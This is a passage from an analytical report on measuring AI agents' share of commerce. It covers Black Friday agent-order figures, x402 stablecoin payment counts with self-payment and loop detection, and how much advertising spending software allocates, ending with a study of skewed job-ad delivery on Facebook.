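Forter's figures come closest to the last two measures. Forter counts orders that an agent completes for the shopper, from finding the product to paying for it. Forter does not specify in its definition whether a person approved the order, so some of these purchases probably belong to the third measure rather than the fourth.

From 26 to 30 November, agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network as in the 2025 peak season. This increase is weak evidence of their share of all orders. If agents placed one order in 6,150 in 2026, for example, they would have placed about one in a million the year before. Better detection can also look like growth. Forter first detected Muse, which Meta had only just introduced, in the week of 21 September. An agent that Forter failed to recognise in 2025 would have been taken for a human customer. 虎嗅网's *美国黑五消费*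 (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Black Friday data, also warns about low starting points, new products and wider monitoring.

The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Part of the gap reflects what agents buy. Their travel orders averaged $509 over 90 days, while their food delivery orders averaged $119. Even so, every category and every agent that Forter lists has an average order above $98.

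*AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025, so agents' share was about 0.05%, or less if the total has grown since.

A week later, Stripe described the same weekend using different measures. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that agents' purchases reached 115 times their 1 September level and an annual rate of more than $1 billion. This is roughly consistent with the earlier figure of $20 million in four days, which works out to $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year, though people usually spend less than they do over Black Friday weekend. Dividing $5 million by 115 suggests that agents' purchases on 1 September were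 only tens of thousands of dollars. Of the people who used agents over the weekend, 41% were doing so for the first time.

Other companies give only upper limits. Lichtenberg reports that the payments company Adyen put agentic transactions below 0.5% of what it processed over the weekend. Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, reports that 55% of the online retailers it sampled on Black Friday received orders from agents, but that these orders came to well below 1% of the total. A retailer counts towards the 55% even if it received only one order from an agent.

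The smallest and most precise figure for AI agents' share of orders is about one in 6,150, from *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026).

Consistent with these low figures, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in October that agentic commerce "remains very small" compared with the rest of the business, even over the next four quarters (quoted in Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents.

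| Figure | What it measures | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 197 times the 2025 level | Orders that agents placed | Forter's merchants, 26–30 November |
| 1 in 6,150 | Share of orders that agents placed | Black Friday orders |
| About 0.05% | Agents' orders as a share of the previous year's payments, by value | Stripe, Black Friday to Cyber Monday |
| Under 0.5% | Share of transactions | Adyen, Black Friday to Cyber Monday |
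| Well under 1% | Share of purchases | Accertify's Black Friday sample |
| 0.4% by number, 0.2% by value | Transactions that agents "mediated" | Global e-commerce, cited in July |

### The trail of the 0.4% figure

The figure in the last row of the table appeared in much of the Black Friday coverage, with different apparent sources. 凤凰网 gives it directly after Adobe's data, so a reader could easily take it for Adobe's. The summary attached to 虎嗅网's article credits it to Forter, but the article itself names no source for it.

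Both readings are probably wrong. Hobart-Williams reports that Mastercard cited the figure in July, as the result of research on global e-commerce. That was four months before Black Friday and two months before Forter first saw Muse. Mastercard spent much of its 30 July earnings call on AI agents, so the call is a sensible place to look for the study's name. Until someone identifies the study, arithmetic is the best guide to what the figure covers.

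The July figure of 0.4% is about 25 times one order in 6,150, which is 0.016%. The dates make the conflict worse. If the July figure had covered the same kinds of orders and merchants as Forter's, 16-fold growth from September to late November would have raised it above 6%, but Adyen and Accertify both found less than 1%.

Order sizes point the same way. If agents place a share *n* of all orders, with an average value of *A*, and everyone else's orders average *B*, then agents' share of total value is

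*nA* / (*nA* + (1 − *n*)*B*).

With *n* at 0.4% and Forter's averages of $218 for agent orders and $98 for ordinary ones, the result is about 0.9%, more than four times the reported 0.2%. To get 0.2%, the average agent order would have to be worth about half an ordinary one, or about $49. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even if the unrounded shares were 0.35% of orders and 0.25% of value, agent orders would still be smaller than average, while in Forter's data they are more than twice the average.

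The 0.4% must therefore include many cheap purchases that are rare among Forter's merchants, which could be takeaway meals, digital goods or small payments for online services. "Mediated" is also a broader word than "placed", and may cover orders that a person paid for after getting help from an assistant in a shop's own app. The figure may also come from a model of the market rather than a count. commercetools quotes a Juniper Research estimate that agentic commerce will be worth $8 billion worldwide in 2026. That is 0.2% of global online sales of $4 trillion, which is the same order of magnitude as the 0.4%.

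The low figures agree more closely. If agents placed one order in 6,150, at Forter's average order values, they would account for about 0.04% of spending, close to Stripe's 0.05%. The agreement may be partly luck, since Stripe's total includes subscriptions and business payments, not just shopping. Still, a few hundredths of one percent is the best-supported estimate of agents' share of spending over the Black Friday weekend at the merchants these companies serve, though the data don't justify applying it worldwide.

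### Purchases that the retail figures leave out

China is the largest gap in these counts. 凤凰网 says that Chinese platforms mostly rely on built-in assistants or on direct links between agents, while the platform's own systems handle the goods, delivery and returns. If Alibaba's assistant Qwen orders dinner in one of Alibaba's shopping apps and the customer pays with Alipay, Visa and Forter may have no record of the purchase. But the platforms have an unusually complete record, from the request to the refund. They could probably produce a better count than anyone in the United States if they separated purchases an assistant suggested from purchases it made.

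The other gap is business purchasing, because companies pay many invoices by bank transfer, which retail and card figures do not cover. Hobart-Williams reports that Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first uses to see significant commercial adoption, and an analyst quoted by PaymentsJournal finds company purchasing more interesting than bots that restock pantries. Some of this would not be new, because companies have long used level 1 software that pays an invoice when it matches an approved order. If its suppliers relabel that software as an agent, the count of agentic purchases could jump without any change in who decides.

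Business agents can also inflate a count of transactions. In an example from Mastercard (2026), a florist asks an agent to set up an online shop, and that one instruction leads to at least four payments, for a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages. Mastercard designed its Agent Pay for Machines service for such chains of payments, including payments of less than a cent, which may settle in stablecoins as well as on cards. A few busy agents could then make more payments than all the human shoppers.

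### How to make a sound count

A card network or statistical office could do the following.

1. Count completed orders and their value after refunds, and keep the number of payments as a separate series.
2. Record two facts about each order: whether an agent submitted it, and whether a person approved it at the time of payment. Each needs a "not known" option, because treating unmarked orders as human would hide most of Forter's agents.
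3. Add up the orders that carry a mark from one of the payment schemes. The agent's supplier, the wallet, the processor and the card network may all report the same food processor, so the office needs a shared order number to remove duplicates. The result is a minimum.
4. Estimate the unmarked orders from a random sample of merchants, including small ones, ones that block agents, and shopping apps that take no cards.
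5. Test the detection software with purchases whose origin is known, some by agents and some by people.
6. Ask a sample of shoppers about particular recent orders. A general question about whether they use AI to shop would bring back the confusion between advice and purchase.
7. Publish the number of orders, their value and the totals they are a share of, every month and for a fixed group of merchants. When the detection software improves, rerun it on older data.

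The fifth step matters most when agents are rare. Suppose that agents place 163 of a million orders. Software that catches 80% of them finds 130. If it also flags one human order in a thousand as an agent's, it adds about 1,000 false alarms and reports a share of 0.11%, about seven times the true share. If the office knows the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, it can correct this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported share, then dividing by the difference between the two rates. This gives (0.113% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%), or about 0.016%. But if the false-alarm rate were really 0.11% rather than 0.1%, the subtraction would leave almost nothing, so the office would need many thousands of test purchases by people before it could trust the answer.

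## Counting payments between machines on public blockchains

A public blockchain is a shared ledger that anyone can read, so researchers can download every transfer, with its time, amount and the addresses on either side, without waiting for a card network to release its figures. But the ledger does not record who controls an address, and one owner can control thousands. Estimates of what AI agents have spent over public blockchains range from about $150,000 to $73 million.

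### How an x402 payment works

x402 is an open protocol that lets software pay for a web resource as part of the web request. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced it in May 2025. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers set aside in the 1990s for a day when people would routinely pay for web pages. That day never came because, as Visa explains, fixed card fees made tiny payments uneconomic. A typical US online card fee is 2.9% plus 30 cents, or thirty times the price of a one-cent purchase. x402 payments use stablecoins instead, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Nearly all are in USDC, a token worth one dollar.

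Suppose an agent working for the granola couple wants today's wholesale price of oats from a data service that charges one cent.

1. The agent asks the service's web server for the price.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, which are one cent in USDC and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation with its wallet's private key. The authorisation states the payer, the recipient, the amount and how long it is valid, and includes a single-use number so that nobody can collect the cent twice.
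4. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
5. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, broadcasts the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee, known as gas. The transfer of the cent is the settlement.
6. The server sends the price.

Only the fifth step appears on the blockchain. *A402* (2026), which proposes a more secure design, points out that facilitators broadcast payments without checking that the seller did the work. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found bug reports of the opposite failure, in which software delivered paid work although the payment had not gone through. The number of settlements therefore only approximates the number of services bought.

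The payer is the wallet that signs the payment, and the recipient is the wallet that receives the money. The facilitator only passes on the instruction and, as the crypto firm Galaxy notes, never holds the funds. The operator is whoever controls the wallets, and one operator may control hundreds of payers and the recipient too. The ledger does not identify operators, and it lists the facilitator's address as the sender of each transaction, so a careless analyst could mistake a few facilitators for all the customers.

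The ledger also doesn't show whether the payer is an AI agent. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, explains that anyone can write a script that makes x402 payments and leaves the same record as an agent. A level 1 script that buys the oat price at six every morning looks the same on the ledger as a level 3 agent that decided to look it up. Even the use of x402 has to be inferred, because the exchange with the web server happens off the blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* notes that the settlement looks like any other USDC transfer made by signed authorisation.

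The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo launched in March 2026, is even harder to count. Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report from the crypto trading firm Keyrock, describes it as handling cards and cryptocurrencies through one web exchange. Dune's *Agentic Payments*, a public dataset, covers only the MPP payments that settle on Tempo, so it omits card payments. Visa reports that MPP settled about $25,000 across 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks. Most of the evidence therefore concerns x402.

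### Who was paying whom on Base

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough count. It covers 280 days of payments, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, on Base, a Coinbase-developed blockchain that carries much of x402's traffic.

They counted a transfer as an x402 payment if the USDC contract recorded the use of a signed authorisation and one of 30 known facilitators broadcast the transfer. This gave 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million. Dropping the facilitator condition would have increased the number of settlements by only 2.6% but raised the total value to $772 million, because the extra transfers averaged about $204 each. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever relayed a signed authorisation would have given $42.3 billion.

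Separating real customers from operators paying themselves was harder. Investigators of fake trading usually look for robotic timing, identical amounts and groups of wallets with a common source of money. Genuine AI agents can show all of these, since they are software, often pay fixed prices, and may get their money from one company account. Ling and colleagues argue that one test still works, which is to check whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They call this test value closure. A company might well fund a thousand agents from one account, but an independent seller would have no reason to send its earnings back to that account.

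To apply the test, they grouped wallets that shared a dedicated funder or had suspiciously similar addresses. They left out exchanges because an exchange funds thousands of unrelated customers. They then sorted the settlements into three tiers.

| Tier | Test | Share of settlements | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | Payer and recipient are the same wallet, or no money ever leaves their group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
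| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's group, or the payer is in no known group | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious tier consists of wallets paying themselves. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within the same two seconds. A wallet that pays itself keeps its money, so it can continue for as long as someone else covers the network fee.

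The other pattern is a loop, in which a funder gives money to many wallets, the wallets pay a central address, and that address returns the money to the funder. The operator lnpay ran one of the largest loops. Its funder started with $10,000 and sent $40 or $50 at a time to 337 wallets. These wallets made 31,551,433 payments, averaging 1.3 cents, to lnpay's central address. The address took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 (98.34%) back to the funder. lnpay produced 23% of all x402 settlements on Base for a net outlay of $6,917.

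Ling and colleagues classed the payments in this loop as internal rather than fictitious because a little money left it. They make no claim about the operator's intentions. A platform that holds money for real customers might move it among its own wallets in much the same way, but those transfers would be bookkeeping, and counts of purchases from independent sellers should exclude them.

Payments like these cost very little to produce. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid $355,583 in network fees for the entire count, about a quarter of a cent per settlement. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, was $142,996. Operators also have a reason to inflate the numbers, since public rankings list services by completed payments and promoters of some crypto tokens cite traffic volume. Settlements fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging a fee per settlement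 on 1 January 2026. Some of the big groups were shutting down at about the same time, so the fee may not be the only cause.

The number of active payers fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 46,791 in December, even though the number of payments rose. Payments per payer increased from 23 to 920. If a service were winning new customers, its number of active payers would normally rise.

The internal tier is the weakest part of the classification because legitimate wallet companies also fund many wallets from one source. Its three largest groups each show at least one other sign of being linked, such as money returning to the funder or most payers starting on the same day. If every group without a second sign actually consisted of independent customers, 72% of settlements would still be fictitious or internal, down from 85%. Removing lnpay entirely lowers the share to 62%.

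### How much independent activity is left

Ling and colleagues put the value of independent activity between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services. The upper figure includes everything they could not prove fictitious.

That catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base lead to only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. The catalogue omits private services, so the lower figure probably misses some real sales. The figure may also include some false sales, because a seller can buy from itself through a wallet with no visible link to its own. It is better read as the amount with the strongest evidence than as a guaranteed minimum.

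The upper figure could be far too high. Ling and colleagues trained models on 438 payers that human reviewers had judged genuine or not, then applied them to the 457,400 payers in the unattributed tier. The models flagged 88% as behaving like manufactured traffic. But the reviewers may have judged payers not genuine just because they looked automated, and real agents look automated too, so Ling and colleagues left this result out of their bounds.

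Independent activity also includes payments by ordinary scripts. Among payers of advertised services, the typical daily swing in activity was 0.79 of the average rate, compared with 0.08 among payers in the fictitious tier, who paid at almost the same rate all night. This pattern suggests that much of the more credible traffic comes from software that people set to work during their day, but it doesn't show how much they let the software decide.

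### How much of it comes from AI agents

Hodge tries to isolate the agents' share. TRM found $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025. It removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. That left $25.62 million of likely commerce, though some of it bought nothing useful to an agent. In late 2025, much of the money went to speculation, including on newly created meme tokens.

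TRM then applied two tests to the payers:

- The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if a facilitator broadcast its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied.
- The strict test also requires the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to have paid more than one seller or to appear in a public registry of agents.

About $154,000 to $1.9 million of the $25.62 million passed (0.6% to 7.5%). Hodge also reports that agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. The strict test's total of $154,000 fits that range, since it averages about $9,600 a month over 16 months.

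The requirement that amounts vary removes a lot of payers. TRM assumes that a real agent explores different services, while a script keeps paying the same price for the same one. Hodge warns that this may understate the total, because many agents have a single purpose. The couple's agent would fail this test if it only ever bought the price of oats for one cent, however cleverly it used the information. An agent that used Firecrawl all day would also look like a script, because the service, which Levine describes in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, charges one cent per query to extract data from web pages.

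Varying prices are not good evidence of an agent either, because some services charge by the amount of data or computing used. A simple script that sends long and short documents to such a service will pay many different prices. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments at 183,820 different prices, all to one address. This wallet would pass a test of price variation, though TRM's earlier screens should exclude it because its seller had no other buyer. A similar script using a popular service would pass those screens too.

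The $1.9 million ceiling could therefore be too low if many agents pay fixed prices or make larger purchases, or too high if many of the payers are scripts. Better evidence would have to come from outside the ledger, such as sellers' request logs or statements from the companies that run the wallets, but little of it is public. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a small online tracker, could match only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses to a named agent.

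Stripe recorded $20 million in shopping orders placed by agents over the Black Friday weekend, about ten times what even TRM's permissive test found in 16 months.

### Why the published totals disagree

All the totals in the table count x402 payments or payments of the same technical form. Chainalysis and Allium are blockchain data companies, and Artemis is the analytics firm that worked with Visa. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports Chainalysis's figures. The dates for Keyrock's total come from OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company.

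| Who counted | Blockchains | Window | What they removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyrock, in Harvey | Not specified | May 2025 to April 2026 | Nothing mentioned | $73m, 176m payments |
| Visa and Artemis | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Wash trades and tests | $15.0m, 109.6m payments |
| TRM, in Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | Unknown facilitators | $52.7m, 198.9m payments |
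| Ling and colleagues | Base | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Unlisted facilitators | $44.1m, 136.7m payments |
| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón | Base | Mid-2025 to the third quarter of 2026 | Nothing mentioned | Over 138m payments |
| Allium, in Levine | Not specified | 30 days | Nothing mentioned | About $3m |
| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days to early August 2026 | Unlisted facilitators | $0.64m, 11.6m payments |
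| Bitquery | Five, including Base and Polygon | August 2026 | Failed and duplicate payments | $2.59bn, 18.3m payments |

Keyrock's total and Visa's cover almost the same period, so the difference comes mainly from what each counted. Artemis removed wash trades, in which wallets pay themselves or pass the same money around, as well as tests. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret so that operators cannot evade them. That is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the $15.0 million. (Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, although its totals work out at about 14 cents.)

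Filtering cannot explain why Keyrock also found $20 million more than TRM, even though TRM covered a longer period and counted more payments. A likelier reason is that Keyrock included some large transfers unrelated to x402. The transfers that Ling and colleagues excluded averaged $204. About 100,000 transfers of that size would account for the difference, and they would be fewer than one in a thousand of Keyrock's payments.

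Bitquery's $2.59 billion has the same problem on a larger scale. It includes every USDC payment made by signed authorisation, and 88% of the money went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Bitquery concludes that almost none of the total came from AI agents. On Base alone, it counted $35.9 million in August, 56 times what Jin and colleagues found there in the 30 days before, although it counted slightly fewer payments.

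Levine gives three figures for what he describes as the same 30 days: $24 million from the website x402.org, about $3 million from Allium, and $1.6 million after Artemis removed wash trades. The $24 million figure may be older than the other two. In July 2026, OpenZeppelin reported it alongside 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. Ling and colleagues counted 64 million settlements on Base in November 2025 but only about 4.4 million a month in the first half of 2026, so a 30-day total of 75 million almost certainly dates from late 2025. *A402*, however, gives $24 million as the total for x402's first seven months.

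Chainalysis counted 138 million payments, which is close to the count by Ling and colleagues for the same blockchain, so its total probably includes the 27 million payments that three wallets made to themselves. Chainalysis also found that about 90% of active wallets received more money within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are funding continuing work, but an operator that keeps topping up its own wallets would produce the same pattern.

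Most of these counts also omit some blockchains. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) describes a month of x402 traffic on a network missing from every itemised list in the table. Eight million payments would be a large addition to a monthly count, but at a cent each they would total only $80,000.

The totals are much closer together after cleaning. Visa and Artemis count $15.0 million, TRM counts $25.6 million, and Ling and colleagues count $12.8 million in the unattributed tier, or $20.3 million with the internal tier included. The periods and blockchains differ, but all four figures are far below the headline totals. They cover payments by any kind of software.

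### The order of work for a new count

1. Fix the dates and the blockchains before looking at the data. One burst of self-payments can add 27 million to a month's count, so a free choice of window is close to a free choice of result.
2. Identify payments by both the signed authorisation and a published list of facilitators. Solana has no equivalent record of the authorisation, so its figures need a looser rule and a separate line.
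3. Resolve the payers. The payer is the wallet that signed, whichever address broadcast the transaction. Then group wallets with a dedicated common funder, leaving out exchanges and other services that fund the general public.
4. Remove self-payments and closed loops, and list internal payments separately. This has to follow the grouping, because a loop through 337 wallets looks like 337 customers until somebody connects them.
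5. Report a lower and an upper figure, with the assumption behind each. Estimate the agents' share last, once with the requirement that prices vary and once without it, so that readers can see how much of the answer depends on that choice.

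## Measuring advertising budgets spent by software

Outside financial markets, advertising is probably the largest established case of software deciding where money goes. Business Quarter's *Global advertising growth forecast rises to 11%* (2026) reports that WPP Media, which buys ad space for large brands, expects advertisers to spend about $1.3 trillion worldwide in 2026. Software helps place roughly 70% of that. Its role ranges from delivering ads under a deal that two people negotiated to choosing the audience, the price and the picture.

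### One ad, from page load to payment

Suppose the granola couple also advertise on ordinary websites, and somebody opens a page of breakfast recipes.

1. As the page loads, its code reports an empty ad space to a supply-side platform, which is software that sells space for websites.
2. That platform sends out a bid request, which describes the page, the space, the device and often the reader.
3. The couple's demand-side platform, which is software that buys space for advertisers, predicts how likely this reader is to order granola.
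4. It turns the prediction into a bid.
5. An auction picks the highest bid. Depending on the auction's rules, the winner pays its own bid or roughly the runner-up's.
6. The ad appears and the platforms record what the couple owe. The companies settle their invoices later.

Everything except the invoices happens within a fraction of a second, so nobody can review a bid before the software makes it. In simple form, the bidding rule is

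bid = predicted chance of a sale × value of a sale × pacing factor.

If an order earns the couple $20 before advertising costs and the reader has a 1 in 5,000 chance of ordering, showing the ad is worth 0.4 cents. With a pacing factor of 0.8, the software bids 0.32 cents, or $3.20 per thousand views, the unit advertisers use to quote prices. A reader who looked at granola yesterday might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ordering, which raises the bid to $16 per thousand.

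The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, tracks what its members pay. Its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) put the price at about $4.42 per thousand in the first quarter. At that price, the couple would lose the first reader and win the second.

The pacing factor makes the budget last. A factor of 0.8 means that the software buys only when it expects at least $1.25 of earnings per dollar spent. If the money is running out too quickly, the software might lower the factor to 0.5, which raises the required earnings to $2 per dollar. The couple choose the budget and can say what a sale is worth, but the platform makes the prediction, which changed the bid fivefold in this example.

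### What the totals count

Forecasters disagree about the size of the advertising market and how to describe software's role in it. In the table, WPP Media's forecast comes from Business Quarter, the research company WARC's from Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026), and the advertising group Dentsu's from its own *Ad Spend Growth Is Projected to Slow to 5.0% in 2026* (2026). The 2025 totals are calculated from each forecaster's growth rate.

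| Forecaster | World total, 2025 | World total, 2026 | Nearest measure of software's role in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPP Media | $1.2tn | $1.3tn | Social media, search and retail media: 71% |
| WARC | $1.2tn | $1.34tn | The same three channels: 66% |
| Dentsu | $1.0tn | $1.06tn | "Algorithmically enabled" spending: 72% |

Dentsu counts ad spending as algorithmically enabled if algorithms are "significantly involved in the buying decision". EMARKETER's *Dentsu flags growing algorithmic influence on ad spend* puts the algorithmically enabled share of ad spending at 71.6%, up from 69.8% in 2025. That is slightly more than the 69% of spending that Dentsu classes as digital, so the algorithmic share may include automated buying of non-digital media, or the two figures may come from different editions of the forecast.

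None of these is a programmatic share, and "programmatic" has several meanings. The research company EMARKETER uses at least three. EMARKETER (2026) has a broad series that includes ads on social networks and blocks of ad space sold without an auction. A narrow series covers only independent exchanges outside the big platforms, and a third leaves out social networks and subtracts intermediaries' fees. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Programmatic advertising poised to dominate global display ad market* cites an EMARKETER forecast that programmatic buying would reach 90% of the world's display spending by 2026. The 90% leaves out search ads, because display ads are the banners and videos around other content.

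The clearest count covers the United States. IAB and PwC's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), which relies largely on unaudited figures from companies that sell ads, divides the $294.6 billion of US internet advertising in 2025 as follows:

- Programmatic: $162.4 billion
- Search: $114.2 billion
- Everything else: $18.0 billion

The programmatic share therefore depends on how search is counted. It is 55% of all internet advertising, or 90% if search is left out. Search ads are also sold mostly by auction, and adding them to the programmatic total raises the share of all internet advertising to 94%. That is a little too high, because the search figure includes some fees for improving a website's ranking.

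IAB and PwC define programmatic advertising as "machine-based buying and selling". Their definition includes open auctions, auctions for invited bidders, advertising networks and self-serve systems such as Meta's. It also includes automated guaranteed deals, in which people agree the price and quantity in advance. Software only delivers the ads in these deals, so the deals are at level 1 of the delegation scale.

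Even in an auction, software may not be choosing whom to pay. An advertiser on Facebook always pays Meta. The software decides who sees the ad, when, and for how much, which is enough to make it machine-allocated spending, but a person chose the recipient. Software picks among many competing sellers for a much smaller share of the money. IAB and PwC put US social media advertising at $117.7 billion. If all of it counts as programmatic, $44.7 billion of programmatic spending went outside social media. If the whole $18.0 billion of non-programmatic spending was on social media, that figure rises to $62.7 billion. Software therefore chose among sellers for at most about a fifth of US internet advertising, and probably less, because the programmatic spending outside social media also includes ads that a single retailer or video site sold through its own system.

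That is still large compared with purchases by AI agents, which were running at just over $1 billion a year at Stripe in late November. But Digiday attributes programmatic growth in 2026 mainly to a change in how advertisers buy, rather than to extra spending. When a company moves a $1 million deal from email to an automated system, programmatic spending rises by $1 million even if the same website shows the same ads.

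### Decisions that moved to the platforms

In a manual campaign, a person chooses the audience, the bids, the wording and where the ads appear. Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+ automate most of those choices. Performance Max, launched in 2021, spreads one budget across Google's services, including Search and YouTube. The advertiser supplies the budget, a goal, text and images.

PPC Land, a trade publication, describes how Advantage+ divides the work.

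| Decision | Manual campaign | Advantage+ sales campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, goal and country | Person | Person |
| Audience | Person | Software, with the person's choices mostly as suggestions |
| Placement across Meta's apps | Person | Software |
| Division of the budget within the campaign | Person | Software |
| Pictures and text | Person | Person supplies them, software varies and combines them |

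A campaign has full Advantage+ status only if the audience, placement and budget are all automated, so an advertiser who excludes even one placement at campaign level loses that status. Meta has also weakened the manual controls. In January 2025 it removed the option to exclude people by detailed interests. In October 2025 it introduced a default that allowed up to 5% of a budget to go to each placement the advertiser had excluded. In August 2026 some advertisers reported that the placement control had disappeared and that they could no longer exclude an unwanted placement, only reduce their bid for it by up to 90%.

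Meta's automated advertising suite, Advantage+, reached an annual revenue run rate of more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from roughly $20 billion at the end of 2024. Meta's total advertising revenue that quarter was $59.36 billion, or $237 billion annualized, so the suite accounted for about a third. Some of the growth may be relabelling, because Meta has determined a campaign's Advantage+ status from its settings since May 2025. An advertiser who keeps the default settings can qualify without choosing Advantage+.

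Meta planned to automate both the creation and buying of ads. Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026* cites a Wall Street Journal report that by the end of 2026 an advertiser would need to submit only a product image or web address and a budget. By late August 2026, Meta had automated most of the buying, but ad creation was further behind. Eight million advertisers were using its AI creative tools, twice as many as about four months earlier. Meta had previewed a tool for producing ads from start to finish in June, but a standard campaign still began with the advertiser's own material. In April, Meta had also let outside AI agents create campaigns directly. That month, IAB and PwC judged that fully autonomous buying was at an early stage across the industry.

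Advantage+ is near the top of level 2 on the delegation scale, and a campaign that software designs from one product photo would be at level 3. None of these products reaches level 4, because the earnings from sales go to the advertiser, and the software cannot spend them on more ads unless the advertiser authorises it.

### Where $1,000 goes

On the open web, part of each advertising dollar goes to companies between the advertiser and the website, and part buys ads that nobody sees. ANA's first study of this, published in 2023, followed $123 million of spending by 21 advertisers. Only 36 cents of each dollar that entered a demand-side platform bought ads that met the study's quality standard. The standard excludes ads that can't be measured, aren't visible on the screen, go to bots, or appear on "made for advertising" sites, which exist mainly to carry ads.

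The figure reached a record 45.1 cents in the latest edition, which covers the second quarter of 2026. Applying the shares reported in ANA (2026) to a budget of $1,000 leaves $175 after the other items.

| Where the money goes | Amount | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for buying platforms, selling platforms and data | $272 | People, through contracts |
| Ads that could not be measured, or on made-for-advertising sites | $175 | Software, within limits that people set |
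| Ads that were not visible | $101 | Software, within the same limits |
| Invalid traffic, such as bots | $1 | Software, within the same limits |
| Ads that met the standard | $451 | Software, within the same limits |

People decided to spend $1,000, set the goal and agreed to terms that cost $272. Software chose which websites received the other $728, one ad view at a time. ANA's figures exclude agency and ad-serving fees, so an advertiser that also employs an agency would pay the agency's fee on top of the $1,000.

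The $1 for invalid traffic is reassuring only if the detection works. IAB and PwC report that bots make up over half of web traffic. Many bots never load an ad, and platforms filter out others before an auction, but an ad shown to a bot that passes for a person would be counted as a success in the table's last row. The $175 for ads that nobody could measure may overstate the loss, since people may well have seen some of them.

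The improvement since 2023 is also less certain than it looks. The share rose from 36.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 43.3% in the first quarter of 2026, but the number of advertisers supplying data also rose, from 35 to 66, so some of the increase could come from the new advertisers. They are volunteers too, and their $160 million of spending that quarter was a tiny part of the market.

The benchmark clearly shows how much human attention still matters. In the second quarter of 2026, the better-performing advertisers paid $7.90 per thousand views and the others paid $6.55. For $1,000, the better performers would get about 127,000 views, of which 84,000 would meet the standard, while the others would get about 153,000, of which 72,000 would meet it. The better performers ran ads on about 19,000 fewer sites and apps. Software did the bidding for both groups, but people at the better-performing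 advertisers had given it a better list of sites and apps to choose from.

The same $1,000 spent through Advantage+ leaves no such record. It all goes to Meta, which then reports how many sales followed. An incrementality test checks such a report by withholding ads from a comparable group and counting how many of them buy anyway. PPC Land cites one test in which Advantage+ caused only 17% of the sales that Meta's system credited to it. If Meta credited the couple's $1,000 with 100 orders at $20 each, the ads would seem to have brought in $2,000. At the 17% rate, they would have caused only 17 of those orders, worth $340, which is $660 less than the couple spent.

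A single test is weak evidence about the typical campaign, and Meta has published better results, including purchases that cost 12% less than in advertisers' usual campaigns across 15 experiments. But the bidding rule explains how such a gap could arise. It rewards a high chance of a sale, whether or not the ad causes it, so it favors showing the ad to people who are already about to order granola.

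### Who ends up seeing the ad

Predicting clicks also shapes the audience in ways the advertiser did not ask for. Suppose men are twice as likely as women to click on an ad for forestry work. The software then bids twice as much to show it to a man. If the going price lies between the two bids, only men will see the ad, although many women would have clicked.

*Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) tested how Facebook's system distributed job ads bought with identical target audiences. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The study also ran ads with nearly transparent images that software could detect but people could not see. Delivery remained skewed, which suggests that Facebook's system used automated image analysis to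 choose who saw each ad before it could learn from users' reactions.

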